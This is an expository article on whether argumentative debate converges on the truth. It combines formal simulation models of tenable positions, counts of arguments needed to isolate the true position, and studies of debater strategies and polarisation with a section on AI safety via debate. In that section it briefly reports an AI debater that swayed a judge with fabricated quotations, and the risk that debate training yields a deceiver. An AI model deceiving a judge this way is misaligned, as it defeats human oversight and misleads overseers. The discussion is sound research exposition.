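# Does debate converge on the truth? How arguments rule out positions and when honest debaters win

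## What it means for a debate to converge on the truth

A debate is an exchange of arguments between parties who defend different views. Whether debate brings people closer to the truth is an old question in philosophy, and two groups of researchers now study it with formal models. Philosophers and game theorists run computer simulations in which artificial debaters argue and revise their views, moving closer to the truth or further from it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that works on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control, study debates in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. They hope the debate will help the judge correctly answer questions that the judge could not have settled alone.

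In either setting, the claim that debate "converges on the truth" can mean at least three things: that the true view has not been ruled out by the end, that the competing views have been ruled out, or that somebody has come to believe the true view. One of these can hold without the others, and a proof or simulation that supports one often leaves the others open. A dispute over two propositions is enough to introduce the vocabulary needed to tell them apart.

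### Positions, arguments and the tenable set

Suppose a town has built a bypass, and its residents disagree about two propositions: p, that the bypass reduced traffic in the town centre, and q, that shops in the centre lost trade. A *position* assigns true or false to every proposition under debate, so two propositions allow four positions, and n propositions allow 2^n. Each proposition is either true or false, so exactly one position matches the facts. In this example, that position assigns true to both p and q.

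An *argument* has one or more premises and a single conclusion. For example, a shopkeeper argues that the bypass took cars out of the centre (p), so the shops lost trade (q). The only position this argument rules out for those who accept it is believing p and denying q. A resident who denies p can ignore the argument, because it concerns only what follows if p is true, and one who believes both p and q already agrees with it. In general, an argument rules out every position that accepts all its premises and rejects its conclusion.

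The *tenable set* is the set of positions that no argument has yet ruled out. T(t) is this set after the first t arguments, so T(0) contains all four positions and T(1), after the shopkeeper has spoken, contains three. The set can shrink or stay the same but never grow, because the model uses classical logic, in which later information cannot restore a refuted position. In real disputes, though, a new fact often defeats an argument that had looked sound. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) defines the tenable set this way and presents the rule as a simplification.

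They also point out that debaters can show that a combination of beliefs is untenable, but no argument can single out one combination as true. The true position gains ground only because others lose it. They compare this asymmetry to Karl Popper's view that observation can refute a universal law but never prove one.

The model is based on the work of Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In *Debate Dynamics*, Betz (2013) simulated debates among artificial debaters to investigate whether critical argument overcomes disagreement and whether it brings opponents closer to the truth. He treated agreement and truth in separate parts of the book, which is sensible because two debaters can agree on something false. His theory of dialectical structures represents a debate as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. In Kopecky's (2025) account of the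 theory, *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*, a debater may add an argument only if at least one position, not necessarily the true one, stays tenable afterwards.

Handfield and colleagues add a stricter rule. Their program picks one position at random as the truth, and in the basic version of the model the two debaters may use only arguments that do not rule out this position. They call such arguments "valid", but in logic textbooks a valid argument is one whose premises, if true, would guarantee a true conclusion, so "truth-preserving" is a clearer name. Suppose the shops lost trade because their customers had started buying online. The shopkeeper's argument is then poor but still truth-preserving, because the only position it rules out is false. Results that assume truth-preserving arguments therefore do not assume good reasoning. But they do assume that the debaters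 never rule out the true position. The debaters do not know which position that is, so the simulation has to block any argument that would rule it out. Handfield and colleagues later relax the rule and let debaters make mistakes.

Few everyday arguments seem to rule out anything so firmly, since someone could accept that traffic fell and still doubt that trade did. Kopecky answers that an inductive or otherwise loose argument can count as a deductive argument with an unstated premise. In the bypass case this might be r, "most of the shops' customers were passing drivers". Once someone states r, the argument rules out only the position that accepts p and r and denies q, so the doubter can still accept p and deny q by rejecting r. This seems a fair way to fit ordinary arguments into the model, but each premise stated this way adds a proposition to the debate, which doubles the number of positions.

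### AI debate

The second body of work began at OpenAI with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way to train AI systems for tasks that people cannot evaluate directly. In the simplest kind of training from human feedback, a person rates a system's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This stops working when the person can no longer tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is the general problem of giving accurate feedback to systems whose work exceeds the skill and time of the people who judge it.

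In the basic game, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how the judge's verdict sets the reward in training. The aim is a game in which honesty is the best strategy for both sides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) contrasts debate with ordinary supervision, in which a human supplies the correct label. In debate, the human judges a contest between two models that defend opposite labels. After training, a system can give its answer without a debate.

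Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passport rules, but learns the decisive fact because each debater has a motive to expose the weak point in the other's case. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the general pattern as repeatedly zooming in on flaws until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a human to judge.

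The debaters in this exchange never compare beaches or mention Hawaii, because a debate follows only one line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, in which an amateur cannot evaluate professional moves but can count the score at the end and infer who probably played better. They support the comparison with a theorem about idealised debaters and judges. In the simulations, by contrast, arguments accumulate and gradually shrink the set of positions. An AI debate may leave most wrong answers undiscussed, so the judge has to take the failure of the best available challenge as evidence that other challenges would have failed too.

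(The word "debate" also has another use in AI research. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates debate before a judge from methods in which several models discuss a question in turn and then take a majority vote. Only the version with a judge is at issue here.)

The proposal rewards whichever debater persuades the judge, so it depends on the truth having an advantage. If correct answers are easier to defend than wrong ones, a system that learns to win will learn to be honest. If they are not, the same training produces a skilled deceiver, and the judge has no independent way of noticing. Irving and colleagues state this assumption as their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they regard whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

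The evidence so far is mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that language models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, as we would expect if the claim were true. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a debater who easily swayed the judge by making up quotations instead of criticising his opponent's mathematics, even though such a lie is simple to expose in principle.

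The simulations have no judge. When a new argument rules out a debater's position, the debater has to move to one that is still tenable. In AI debate, the belief that matters is the judge's, and an argument counts only to the extent that the judge accepts it. The debaters need not believe what they defend, and changing one's mind is a losing move. If Alice had answered Bob's case for Bali with "no, Hawaii", she should have lost, because she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice.

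### Survival, elimination and adoption

These terms let us define the three meanings of convergence precisely. *Survival* means that the true position stays in the tenable set. *Elimination* means that some or all of the false positions leave it. *Adoption* means that a debater or a judge ends up holding the true position. The bypass dispute, where p and q are both true, can produce any one of these without the other two.

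Survival is the easiest to get. Suppose two residents both deny p, and one of them walks away before either has offered an argument. All four positions remain tenable, including the true one, but neither resident holds it. Handfield and colleagues allow for this refusal in their model. Debates in the model can also stall later, when several positions are still tenable but neither debater has another argument that fits their way of arguing and preserves the truth.

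Elimination on its own can lead the residents to a false position. Suppose they make three arguments. The first is the shopkeeper's "p, therefore q". The second is "p, therefore not q", because a quieter centre is more pleasant to shop in, so trade held up. The third is "not p, therefore q", because if the traffic is as bad as ever, it must be driving customers away. The first and third each rule out one of the three false positions, and the second rules out the true one. The only position left is that the bypass did nothing for traffic and the shops lost trade. Any debater who respects all three arguments has to accept it, so the residents agree completely but are wrong about the bypass. The outcome still meets Kopecky's condition that some position must remain tenable. Someone who saw only the positions being eliminated and the final consensus could not tell this debate from a successful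 one.

If at least one position must remain, then the true one must survive any debate that eliminates every false one. The danger is that a debate eliminates the true position along with nearly all the false ones.

The true position can be adopted without surviving only if there is a judge, or someone else whom the arguments do not bind. Suppose the only argument made is "p, therefore not q", which rules out the true position and leaves the three false ones. A judge who has lived in the town for years might be unable to say what is wrong with the argument and still believe, correctly, that traffic and trade both fell. The verdict is then right, but the debate did not contribute to it. Simulated debaters may hold only tenable positions, so they can adopt the true position only if it has survived.

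Debaters can, however, reach the truth long before every false position has been ruled out. In an example from Handfield and colleagues, three propositions are under debate, all of them true, and five positions are still tenable. One debater already holds the truth. The other is wrong about only the first proposition, and then makes an argument that happens to rule out their own position. Two tenable positions are equally close, each requiring a change of mind about one proposition. One is the truth, and the other is wrong about two propositions. In the model, the debater moves to one of the two at random. There is therefore a probability of one half that both debaters hold the truth while three false positions remain tenable, and the arguments so far do not favour the truth over those three.

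In the simulations, when the true position survives and every false one is eliminated, all debaters adopt the truth because it is the only position left. In AI debate, however, an honest debater can answer every false claim to an expert's satisfaction and still lose because the judge did not follow the answers or did not want to believe them. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already likes its conclusion. The title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) indicates that the same method can also work with one kind of judge and fail with another.

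Irving and colleagues use "convergence" in another sense, for the point at which further statements stop changing the judge's mind. They write that the method is not working if every new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end. Researchers can measure this kind of convergence without knowing the right answer, by asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. But a judge can settle firmly on a falsehood. And when researchers use debate to train a system, even a judge who is nearly always right may not be enough, because what matters is what the system learns. Lechner and colleagues prove that a small number of mistaken verdicts can lead to a large error in learning.

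## How arguments shrink the set of tenable positions

Elimination is the easiest kind of convergence to study exactly, because we can do it by counting positions. We can work out how many positions a single argument can rule out, and how many arguments it takes to leave only the true one.

### What one argument removes

An argument with k premises removes the positions that accept all its premises but reject its conclusion. These positions agree on k + 1 propositions and can differ on the other n − k − 1, so the argument removes 2^(n−k−1) of the 2^n positions, or one in every 2^(k+1). An argument with one premise removes a quarter of all positions, one with two premises removes an eighth, and one with three removes a sixteenth. Each extra premise halves the share removed because it gives opponents another premise to deny.

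The bypass dispute involves three propositions once the residents also argue about who the customers were. Let P1 be that the bypass reduced traffic in the centre, P2 that the shops lost trade, and P3 that most of the shops' customers were passing drivers. Suppose all three are true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the true position is (1,1,1).

One resident argues that traffic fell and the shops kept their trade, so most customers cannot have been passing drivers. In symbols, this is "P1 and not-P2, therefore not-P3", which Handfield and colleagues use as a worked example. The argument rules out the position (1,0,1) and leaves the other seven. One premise and the conclusion are false, but the argument is still truth-preserving, because anyone who holds the true position rejects the false premise and so does not have to accept the conclusion.

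The shopkeeper might say instead that traffic fell and most customers were passing drivers, so the shops lost trade. A third resident might say that most customers were passing drivers and the shops kept their trade, so traffic cannot have fallen. These arguments have different conclusions, but each removes only (1,0,1), so Handfield and colleagues count them as the same argument. They find 8n(n−1)(n−2)/6 distinct arguments with two premises, because there are n(n−1)(n−2)/6 ways to choose three propositions and eight ways to assign truth values to them. This gives 8 arguments when n = 3, 32 when n = 4 and 9,120 when n = 20. Exactly one of the eight assignments matches the facts, so one argument in eight removes the truth.

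The tenable set never grows, which in symbols is T(t+1) ⊆ T(t). In a debate over n propositions, an argument with k premises removes at most 2^(n−k−1) positions from the set. It removes fewer if earlier arguments have already removed some of the positions it rules out. Kopecky gives an example with five propositions in which two arguments leave 26 of the 32 positions. In a debate of that size, a two-premise argument rules out four positions, so two such arguments leave 24 if they rule out entirely different positions and 26 if they have two in common.

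Two arguments together can also rule out a position that neither rules out alone. *Justifying Inference to the Best Explanation as a Practical Meta-Syllogism* (Betz 2011) distinguishes complete positions from partial ones, which take a view on only some of the propositions. A partial position is coherent as long as at least one way of completing it respects every argument. Take a resident who believes that traffic fell and that the shops kept their trade, but has no opinion about the customers. This position survives the argument that removes (1,0,1), because the resident can deny P3. But a second argument from the same two premises to the opposite conclusion, P3, removes (1,0,0) as well. The position can then no longer be completed, and the resident must give up one of the two beliefs.

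In the same way, it takes a further argument to corner a doubter who rejects the hidden premise of a loose everyday argument.

### The fewest arguments that isolate the truth

With three propositions and two premises per argument, each argument removes exactly one position. There are seven false positions, so isolating the truth takes seven arguments. One way to do it is this:

| Argument | Position removed | Positions left |
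|---|---|---|
| P1 and not-P2, therefore not-P3 | (1,0,1) | 7 |
| P1 and not-P2, therefore P3 | (1,0,0) | 6 |
| P1 and P2, therefore P3 | (1,1,0) | 5 |
| P2 and P3, therefore P1 | (0,1,1) | 4 |
| not-P1 and P2, therefore P3 | (0,1,0) | 3 |
| not-P1 and P3, therefore P2 | (0,0,1) | 2 |
| not-P1 and not-P2, therefore P3 | (0,0,0) | 1 |

When n is 4 or more, it takes at least eight two-premise arguments to rule out every false position. Each argument removes more positions in a larger debate, but always an eighth of the total, so seven arguments leave at least an eighth. That is at least two positions, and at least one of them is false.

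That minimum does not rise with n, but the positions closest to the truth give a second minimum that does. Call a position a neighbour of the truth if it is wrong about exactly one proposition. There are n neighbours, and no truth-preserving argument can remove two of them. Suppose an argument removes both the neighbour that is wrong only about P1 and the neighbour that is wrong only about P2. All the positions an argument removes agree on every proposition it mentions. These two neighbours disagree about P1 and P2, so the argument mentions neither. Both neighbours agree with the truth on everything else, so the argument must also remove the truth. Each neighbour therefore needs its own argument, and full elimination takes at least n arguments.

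The Alon–Füredi theorem is a more general form of this result. If the positions are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, each argument removes the corners that lie on one hyperplane, a flat slice through the cube. As *Small Boolean Sections in Alon–Füredi Covers* (2026) states the theorem, it takes at least n hyperplanes to cover every corner except one and leave that one uncovered. *On almost k-covers of hypercubes* (2019) gives a simple cover that uses exactly n, one for each coordinate. In a debate, this cover is a list of bare assertions ("traffic fell", "the shops lost trade" and so on), each of which removes half of all positions.

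Real arguments have premises, so n of them are never enough to rule out every false position. If n were enough, each would have to remove exactly one neighbour of the truth. We can word any such argument so that its premises and conclusion are all true. But a person who is wrong about everything rejects every true premise, so none of these arguments rules out that person's position, and at least one more is needed.

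The same reasoning shows that no number of sound arguments, which reach true conclusions from true premises, can rule out every position except the true one. In the table, only the arguments that remove (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and (0,1,1) can be worded as sound arguments. Removing (0,0,0) requires a false premise, as in the last row's argument that even if traffic had not fallen and the shops had kept their trade, most customers would still have been passing drivers. A debate in which everyone argued only from true premises would therefore never refute the most mistaken participant.

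The neighbour condition also appears in logic, in the study of formulas with a single solution. An argument is logically equivalent to a clause, which is a statement that at least one of several things holds. For example, "P1 and P3, therefore P2" means that P1 is false, P3 is false or P2 is true. *Breaking the PPSZ Barrier for Unique 3-SAT* (2013) calls a clause critical for a variable if the solution makes only one part of the clause true, and that part concerns the variable. An argument that removes a neighbour of the truth is a critical clause. If a variable has no critical clause, changing its value gives a second solution.

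Well-chosen arguments can come close to these minimums. Seven two-premise arguments, like those in the table, settle the first three propositions. "P1 and P2, therefore P4" settles a fourth, and one similar argument settles each of the rest. The total is n + 4, which equals the minimum of eight when n = 4. With 20 propositions, 24 such arguments remove all 1,048,575 false positions.

### Arguing without knowing where the truth is

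To follow that plan, a debater would have to know the truth already. At the other extreme is a debater who draws truth-preserving arguments at random and sometimes repeats one. When n = 3 there are seven such arguments with two premises, one for each false position. The first draw always removes something. When j false positions remain, the chance that the next draw removes one of them is j/7, so the average wait is 7/j draws. The average total is

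7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7) ≈ 18.

So random arguing takes about two and a half times as many arguments as necessary. Ruling out the last false position takes seven of the 18, and the chance of ruling them all out in only seven draws is below 1 per cent.

In larger debates, most of the delay comes from removing the neighbours of the truth, the positions with a single error. A random truth-preserving argument with two premises removes a neighbour with probability 3/7, whatever the size of the debate, and each of the n neighbours is equally likely to be removed. Removing all of them takes (7/3) × n × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n) random arguments on average. For 20 propositions that is about 168 arguments, whereas a well-informed debater would need 24. In a debate of that size, one random argument in seven rules out a position that is wrong about nearly everything, but only about one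 in 47 rules out a given neighbour, so random arguments tend to remove badly wrong positions early and nearly correct ones late.

### When full elimination is certain

Random arguing converges on the truth, though slowly. Suppose the true position is in the initial set, every argument the debaters accept preserves it, and each step removes each remaining false position with probability at least some fixed ε > 0. A given false position is then still tenable after t arguments with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. There are 2^n − 1 false positions, so the probability that any of them is left is at most (2^n − 1)(1 − ε)^t. This bound falls towards zero as t grows, so the tenable set eventually shrinks to the true position alone.

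This is the basic convergence result for elimination. It requires that the true position is among the tenable ones at the start, that no accepted argument rules it out, that debaters can attack every false position, and that they keep arguing. It also assumes that the list of propositions stays the same.

If the residents start by assuming something false, they exclude the true position before the debate begins. For example, if they all agree in advance that traffic did not fall, they discard four positions, including the true one. The last four arguments in the table would then remove all the remaining positions. Under Kopecky's rule that some position must remain tenable, the debaters could not make the last of these arguments, and they would end up agreeing on something false. The set also lacks a true position if a proposition is so vague that there is no fact about whether it holds,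 as might be the case with whether the shops "lost trade".

If the truth is there at the start, accepting one argument that removes it is enough to lose it for good.

Debaters may also be unable to attack some false position, even when all of them argue correctly. Kopecky (2022), in *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents*, allows each set of premises to appear in only one argument. This looks like a harmless way to prevent repetition. But suppose that the residents, using two-premise arguments only, make these three:

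- not-P1 and not-P2, therefore not-P3
- not-P1 and not-P3, therefore not-P2
- not-P2 and not-P3, therefore not-P1

Each argument removes one false position and leaves the true one tenable. But an argument against (0,0,0), the position that is wrong about everything, would need two of the three denials as its premises, and the residents have already used every pair, so that position can no longer be removed. With more propositions there are other premises to draw on, so this exact problem is unlikely in a large debate. Still, in a sample of longer simulations that Kopecky meant to run until only one position was left, one run stopped early, presumably because the debaters could not find another admissible argument.

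A debater's way of arguing can also exclude the arguments that are still needed. This is how debates deadlock in the simulations by Handfield and colleagues. Deadlock is less likely in Betz's earlier simulations because debaters who run out of suitable arguments use random ones instead.

Most debates stop too soon to isolate the truth. Handfield and colleagues give each debate a fixed probability of continuing after every turn. In one set of their results this probability is 0.8, which gives an average of four turns, and four two-premise arguments cannot rule out seven false positions. Some debates last longer, but a debater who drew truth-preserving arguments at random would isolate the truth in only about 4 per cent of all debates. With a continuation probability of 0.99, or 99 turns on average, the figure rises to about 84 per cent.

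The list of propositions may also grow. Suppose the residents have reached (1,1,1) and somebody asks whether the new car park has brought in shoppers from other towns. The one tenable position splits into two, (1,1,1,0) and (1,1,1,1). In general, a new proposition doubles the tenable set, because each position in the set can accept or reject it. The rule that the set never grows therefore holds only for a fixed list. Adding a proposition doesn't rule out the truth about the old ones, but it gives the debaters new false positions to remove.

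Each new proposition doubles the number of positions, so the set of tenable positions shrinks only if the debaters introduce arguments fast enough. In one version of Kopecky's model, the debate starts with 15 propositions and grows to 20. Each step has a 10 per cent chance of adding a proposition and a 90 per cent chance of adding an argument, so there are about nine arguments for every new proposition. Whether that is enough depends on how many premises the arguments have. As a rough calculation, if debaters chose arguments at random, a two-premise argument would remove an eighth of the remaining positions on average. Nine of them would leave about 30 per cent, which a new proposition would double to 60 per cent, so the set would still shrink. Nine three-premise arguments would leave about 56 per cent, which would double to 112 per cent, so the set would grow. Kopecky's debaters use two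 or three premises by default and do not choose purely at random, so the calculation does not describe his runs exactly. His list of propositions also stops growing at 20, after which the arguments can catch up.

### Measuring how far a debate has gone

The number of arguments is a poor measure of progress, since some arguments remove a quarter of the positions and others remove none. Betz's measure, *inferential density*, uses the size of the tenable set instead. If σ positions remain, the density is

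D = (n − log₂ σ) / n.

At the start σ is 2^n, so D is 0. When one position remains, log₂ σ is 0 and D is 1. It takes n halvings to reduce 2^n positions to one, and D is the fraction of those halvings completed. In the three-proposition debate, the first argument raises D from 0 to 0.06, and the last raises it from 0.67 to 1.

Kopecky shows that the density D equals one minus the normalised entropy of the debate, where entropy measures how much freedom the arguments leave. With 20 propositions and a density of 0.4, a debater has as much freedom as someone making 12 independent yes-or-no choices. At a density of 0.8, only four such choices remain, leaving 16 positions out of more than a million. Following Betz, Kopecky ends most of his simulations at a density of 0.8. Adding a proposition to a debate that has n propositions multiplies the density by n/(n + 1), so the residents' question about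 the car park lowers the density of their debate from 1 to 0.75.

Density does not indicate whether the truth has survived. The residents in the earlier example reached a density of 1 by arguing themselves into a single false position. Even when the truth has survived, a high density does not identify it among the remaining positions. At a density of 0.8 in a debate over 20 propositions, 16 positions remain. Fifteen of them are false, and all 16 have withstood the same arguments.

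As the comparison to Popper suggests, refutation alone confirms a view only once arguments have ruled out every rival, and only if they have not also ruled out the truth. Handfield and colleagues point out that a debater who must abandon a position cannot tell which of the remaining ones is nearest the truth, and may move further from it.

Each refutation raises the probability of the remaining positions for someone who starts out thinking all positions equally likely and trusts every argument. Each remaining position then has a probability of 1/σ, which at a density of 0.8 is still only one in 16. Since this probability is the same for all of them, any preference among them must rest on something other than the arguments' power to refute.

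Betz suggests robustness as one such source. He calls a partial position robust if there are many ways to complete it coherently, and he argues that robustness is a reasonable aim because settling the questions a robust position leaves open is less likely to overturn it. This may be good advice for someone who has to take a view in the middle of a debate, but the more robust position can be false. After the first argument in the table, there are four ways to complete the false view that most customers were not passing drivers, and only three ways to complete the true view that they were.

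## How debaters choose arguments and revise their views

We can count tenable positions without knowing what anyone believes. To find out whether debaters adopt the truth, we also need to model which arguments they make and which position they adopt next when an argument rules out their current one.

### Moving to the nearest tenable position

In all the simulations covered here, debaters keep their position until an argument rules it out, then move to the nearest tenable one. The distance between two positions is the number of propositions on which they differ (the Hamming distance), so debaters change their minds on as few propositions as possible. If several tenable positions are equally near, they choose one at random.

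Kopecky (2023), in *Argumentation-induced rational issue polarisation*, argues that it is rational for debaters to change their views no more than they must. Earlier arguments led them to their current position, and moving to a distant one would give the latest argument far more weight than the earlier ones. For Handfield and colleagues, it is enough that debaters cannot tell which remaining position is nearest the truth, and so have little reason to move further than necessary.

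Neither reason implies that the nearest position is better, as the earlier example of a debater who refuted their own position showed. In the bypass dispute, the first resident holds (0,1,1), which is wrong only about traffic, and the second holds the truth, (1,1,1). The first resident argues that traffic did not fall and the shops lost trade, so most of the customers cannot have been passing drivers. This rules out (0,1,1). Earlier arguments have already ruled out (0,0,1), so the nearest tenable positions are the truth and (0,1,0), which is wrong about two propositions. The resident is therefore as likely to move further from the truth as to reach it, even though the argument is truth-preserving.

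When a two-premise argument opens a debate, anyone it refutes has three equally near alternatives, each of which changes their view of one of the argument's three propositions. A debater who is wrong about one proposition corrects the mistake with probability 1/3 and otherwise adds a second. A debater who is wrong about two improves with probability 2/3, and one who is wrong about all three always improves. Across the seven false combinations, a refutation adds an average of 1/7 of a true belief. If arguments could also refute the true combination, the average change would be exactly zero. The revision rule alone therefore does not move debaters towards the truth, and the small gain arises only because no argument can refute a debater who is right about all three propositions.

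### Sixteen ways to choose an argument

Handfield and colleagues define a debater's strategy by two choices, one for the premises and one for the conclusion. The premises can be statements that the speaker accepts (S+) or that the other debater accepts (O+), or they can include at least one that the speaker rejects (S−) or that the other debater rejects (O−). The conclusion has the same four options, which gives sixteen combinations. The label for the premises comes first, so the resident in the example, who believed both premises and whose opponent rejected the conclusion, used S+O−. If several distinct arguments fit a debater's strategy and preserve the truth, the debater picks one at random. A seventeenth option, Exit, ends the debate for both sides before it starts.

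Each strategy determines whose position is at risk:

| Group | Strategies | Whose position an argument can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | S+S− | Always the speaker's, sometimes the other's too |
| Bold | O+O− | Always the other's, sometimes the speaker's too |
| Conservative | S+S+, S−S+, S−S− | Only the other's |
| Conservative | O+O+, O−O+, O−O− | Only the speaker's |
| Compromising | S−O−, O+S+ | Only the other's |
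| Compromising | S+O+, O−S− | Only the speaker's |
| Compromising | S+O−, O+S− | Either or both |
| Refusenik | S−O+, O−S+, Exit | Nobody's |

A debater who uses S+S− looks for beliefs of their own that count against another of their beliefs. O+O− is closer to the method of Socrates, who refuted people using what they had already granted. Both guarantee that someone has to revise their views, unless the person under attack already holds the truth. By contrast, a refusenik who does take part can keep arguing without making anyone revise their views. With S−O+, for example, the speaker rejects a premise and the other debater already accepts the conclusion.

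### Accuracy and agreement

Handfield and colleagues compare strategies on two measures. *Accuracy* is the share of a debater's beliefs that are true, averaged over the two debaters, and *consensus* is the share of propositions on which they agree. Debaters start from random positions, so both measures average 0.5 at first.

With three propositions, the results can be calculated exactly. The state of a debate at any moment consists of its tenable set and the two debaters' positions. The next step depends only on this state, so the debate is a Markov chain. The true position is always tenable and each of the seven false ones may or may not be, so there are 2^7 = 128 possible tenable sets. Counting every pair of positions the debaters could hold within each set gives 2,816 states.

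They then work out the probability of passing from each state to each other state. In the example above, the first resident gets the next turn with probability 1/2, because the model chooses the speaker at random. Ignoring the order of the premises, three arguments fit the resident's strategy. One would rule out the truth, so the model blocks it, and the other two rule out (0,1,1). The resident then moves to the truth with probability 1/2. If the second resident uses S+S−, they have nothing to say, so the probability that both hold the truth after the next turn is 1/4. Handfield and colleagues put all such probabilities in a matrix and use matrix algebra to calculate the expected accuracy at the end of a debate. Four propositions would require about 2.5 million states, so for larger debates they instead simulate at least 200,000 debates for each pair of strategies.

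In the three-proposition results, pairs with at least one bold debater tend to be the most accurate. Two conservative debaters do much worse, and so do two refuseniks, who never change their positions and so stay at 0.5 on average. Pairs with a compromising debater and no bold one vary widely. Some compromising strategies bring debaters to agreement quickly, while others keep them apart for a long time.

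Much of this variation follows from how each strategy works once the debaters agree. Both debaters then accept the same things, so the sixteen strategies reduce to four kinds. Only the kind with accepted premises and a rejected conclusion can rule out the shared position. Four of the sixteen strategies are of this kind, the two bold ones and the compromising pair S+O− and O+S−. If neither debater uses any of these, they will never leave a false position once they share it. For instance, two debaters who both use S+O+ revise their views only while they disagree. Once they agree, they can only reinforce their shared position, whether or not it is true.

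### Stalemate and silence

A debate reaches stalemate when the debaters' strategies leave them with no usable arguments while several positions are still tenable. Suppose that one resident holds the truth, (1,1,1), another holds (0,0,0), and both use S+S+, arguing from their own beliefs to their own beliefs. With three propositions, such an argument removes only a position that differs from the speaker's in one belief. For example, when the first resident argues that traffic fell and the shops lost trade, so most customers were passing drivers, this removes (1,1,0). Together the residents can remove six of the seven false positions, leaving only their own two. Once they have, neither has changed any beliefs, and they still disagree about all three propositions.

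Self-critics do the reverse and adopt the truth before they have eliminated its rivals. A debater who uses S+S− always has an argument against their own position while it is false, but has none once they reach the truth, because every argument that fits the strategy would rule out the truth. Handfield and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They write in the main text that bold debaters keep producing arguments until one position remains, but in the appendix's formal model, an S+S− debater who holds the truth passes. This account follows the appendix.

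Two self-critics debating three propositions are certain to reach the truth if the debate lasts long enough. They need at most seven arguments between them, because each argument rules out a false position that the speaker holds. They may not rule out every false position. If both start at the truth, neither makes an argument, and all eight positions stay tenable.

If only the self-critic speaks, they abandon one position after another, and their route doesn't depend on where the truth lies until they reach it. The truth is therefore equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of eight positions. On average, the self-critic refutes three and a half false positions before reaching the truth and leaves the other three and a half tenable. They have to eliminate all seven only one time in eight. Moving to the nearest tenable position is no quicker, on average, than trying the positions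 in random order.

The self-critic runs out of arguments only because the program blocks every argument against the truth. A debater who understood the rules and had no arguments left could infer that they were right. A real self-critic who has reached the truth may well think of a bad argument against it and be persuaded.

### Betz's random debates and four strategies

Betz built up his simulations in stages. He started with random debates, added background knowledge and then gave the debaters strategies.

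In the random debates, the debaters share no background knowledge, and new arguments have randomly chosen premises and conclusions. Betz used these debates to test the simple hypothesis that consensus depends on how far the debaters agreed at the start and on inferential density, which measures how far arguments have narrowed the set of tenable positions. He found that the shape of this set also has a large influence. The tenable positions form separate groups in what he calls fragmented debates and a single group in compact ones.

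Betz compared 78 pairs of positions from fragmented debates with 76 pairs from compact ones. Each pair agreed on more than 80 per cent of sentences at a density of 0.4. In both groups, average agreement at first fell as the debate went on. In the fragmented debates it began to rise at a density of 0.6 and was well above 95 per cent by 0.8, while in the compact debates it stayed lower until a density of at least 0.9. His explanation is that two similar positions tend to lie on the same island, and further arguments shrink the island and push them together.

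The revision rule helps keep debaters on their island, because the nearest tenable position is usually on it. Quick agreement between like-minded debaters is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since agreement can increase on every island and at most one island contains the truth.

Background knowledge consists of claims that the debaters take for granted. By the previous section's count, a two-premise argument normally rules out an eighth of all positions. If everyone already accepts both premises, the argument rules out half of the positions still open to them, because they can only choose whether to accept the conclusion. Arguments from shared claims can therefore settle a dispute much faster, provided that those claims are true.

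Betz's four strategies all support a conclusion that the speaker accepts. In *fortify*, the speaker argues from premises the speaker accepts, and in *convert*, from premises the opponent accepts. *Attack* is fortify with the further condition that the opponent rejects the conclusion, and *undercut* adds the same condition to convert. Handfield and colleagues match fortify to their S+S+ and convert to their O+S+, but have no exact equivalent of the other two. When debaters have a view on every proposition, an undercutting argument always refutes the opponent, because the opponent accepts its premises but rejects its conclusion. An attack refutes the opponent only if the opponent also accepts its premises.

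Betz thinks argument brings opponents closer to the truth, as his book's subtitle, *How Controversy Improves Our Beliefs*, indicates. Some of his rules make convergence easier than it is in Handfield and colleagues' later model. His debaters can fall back on random arguments, so a stalemate like the one between the two residents cannot stop them, and each debate ends only when the tenable set has shrunk past a fixed threshold. In the later model, a debate may end at any moment, and speakers are chosen at random instead of taking turns. An optimistic result under Betz's rules therefore may not hold for debaters who stop when they run out of things they want to say.

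### How argument can drive rational debaters apart

Kopecky used Betz's four strategies and revision rule to study whether debaters polarise, meaning that they form groups which grow more alike internally and more different from one another. This concerns only their beliefs about the issues, not whether they dislike each other. In his 2022 simulations, 50 debaters argued about 20 propositions until the density reached 0.8. He did 1,000 runs for each strategy, and all the debaters in a run used the same one. He measured *group divergence*, which compares a debater's average distance from members of other groups with their average distance from members of their own. It would be 1 for two unanimous groups that disagreed about everything.

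| Strategy | Whose premises | Average divergence, 50 debaters and 20 propositions | Average divergence, 20 debaters and 10 propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The speaker's | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Fortify | The speaker's | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Undercut | The opponent's | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Convert | The opponent's | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Polarisation tended to rise under every strategy, and it rose most when debaters argued from their own premises. Whether their arguments were critical mattered less. Debaters changed position most often under undercutting, the most aggressive of the four strategies, but it left them much less divided than attack did. These are tendencies, and single runs varied a good deal. Divergence reached at least 0.4 in about 43 per cent of attack runs and about 19 per cent of convert runs, and few runs under any strategy ended with two clearly opposed camps.

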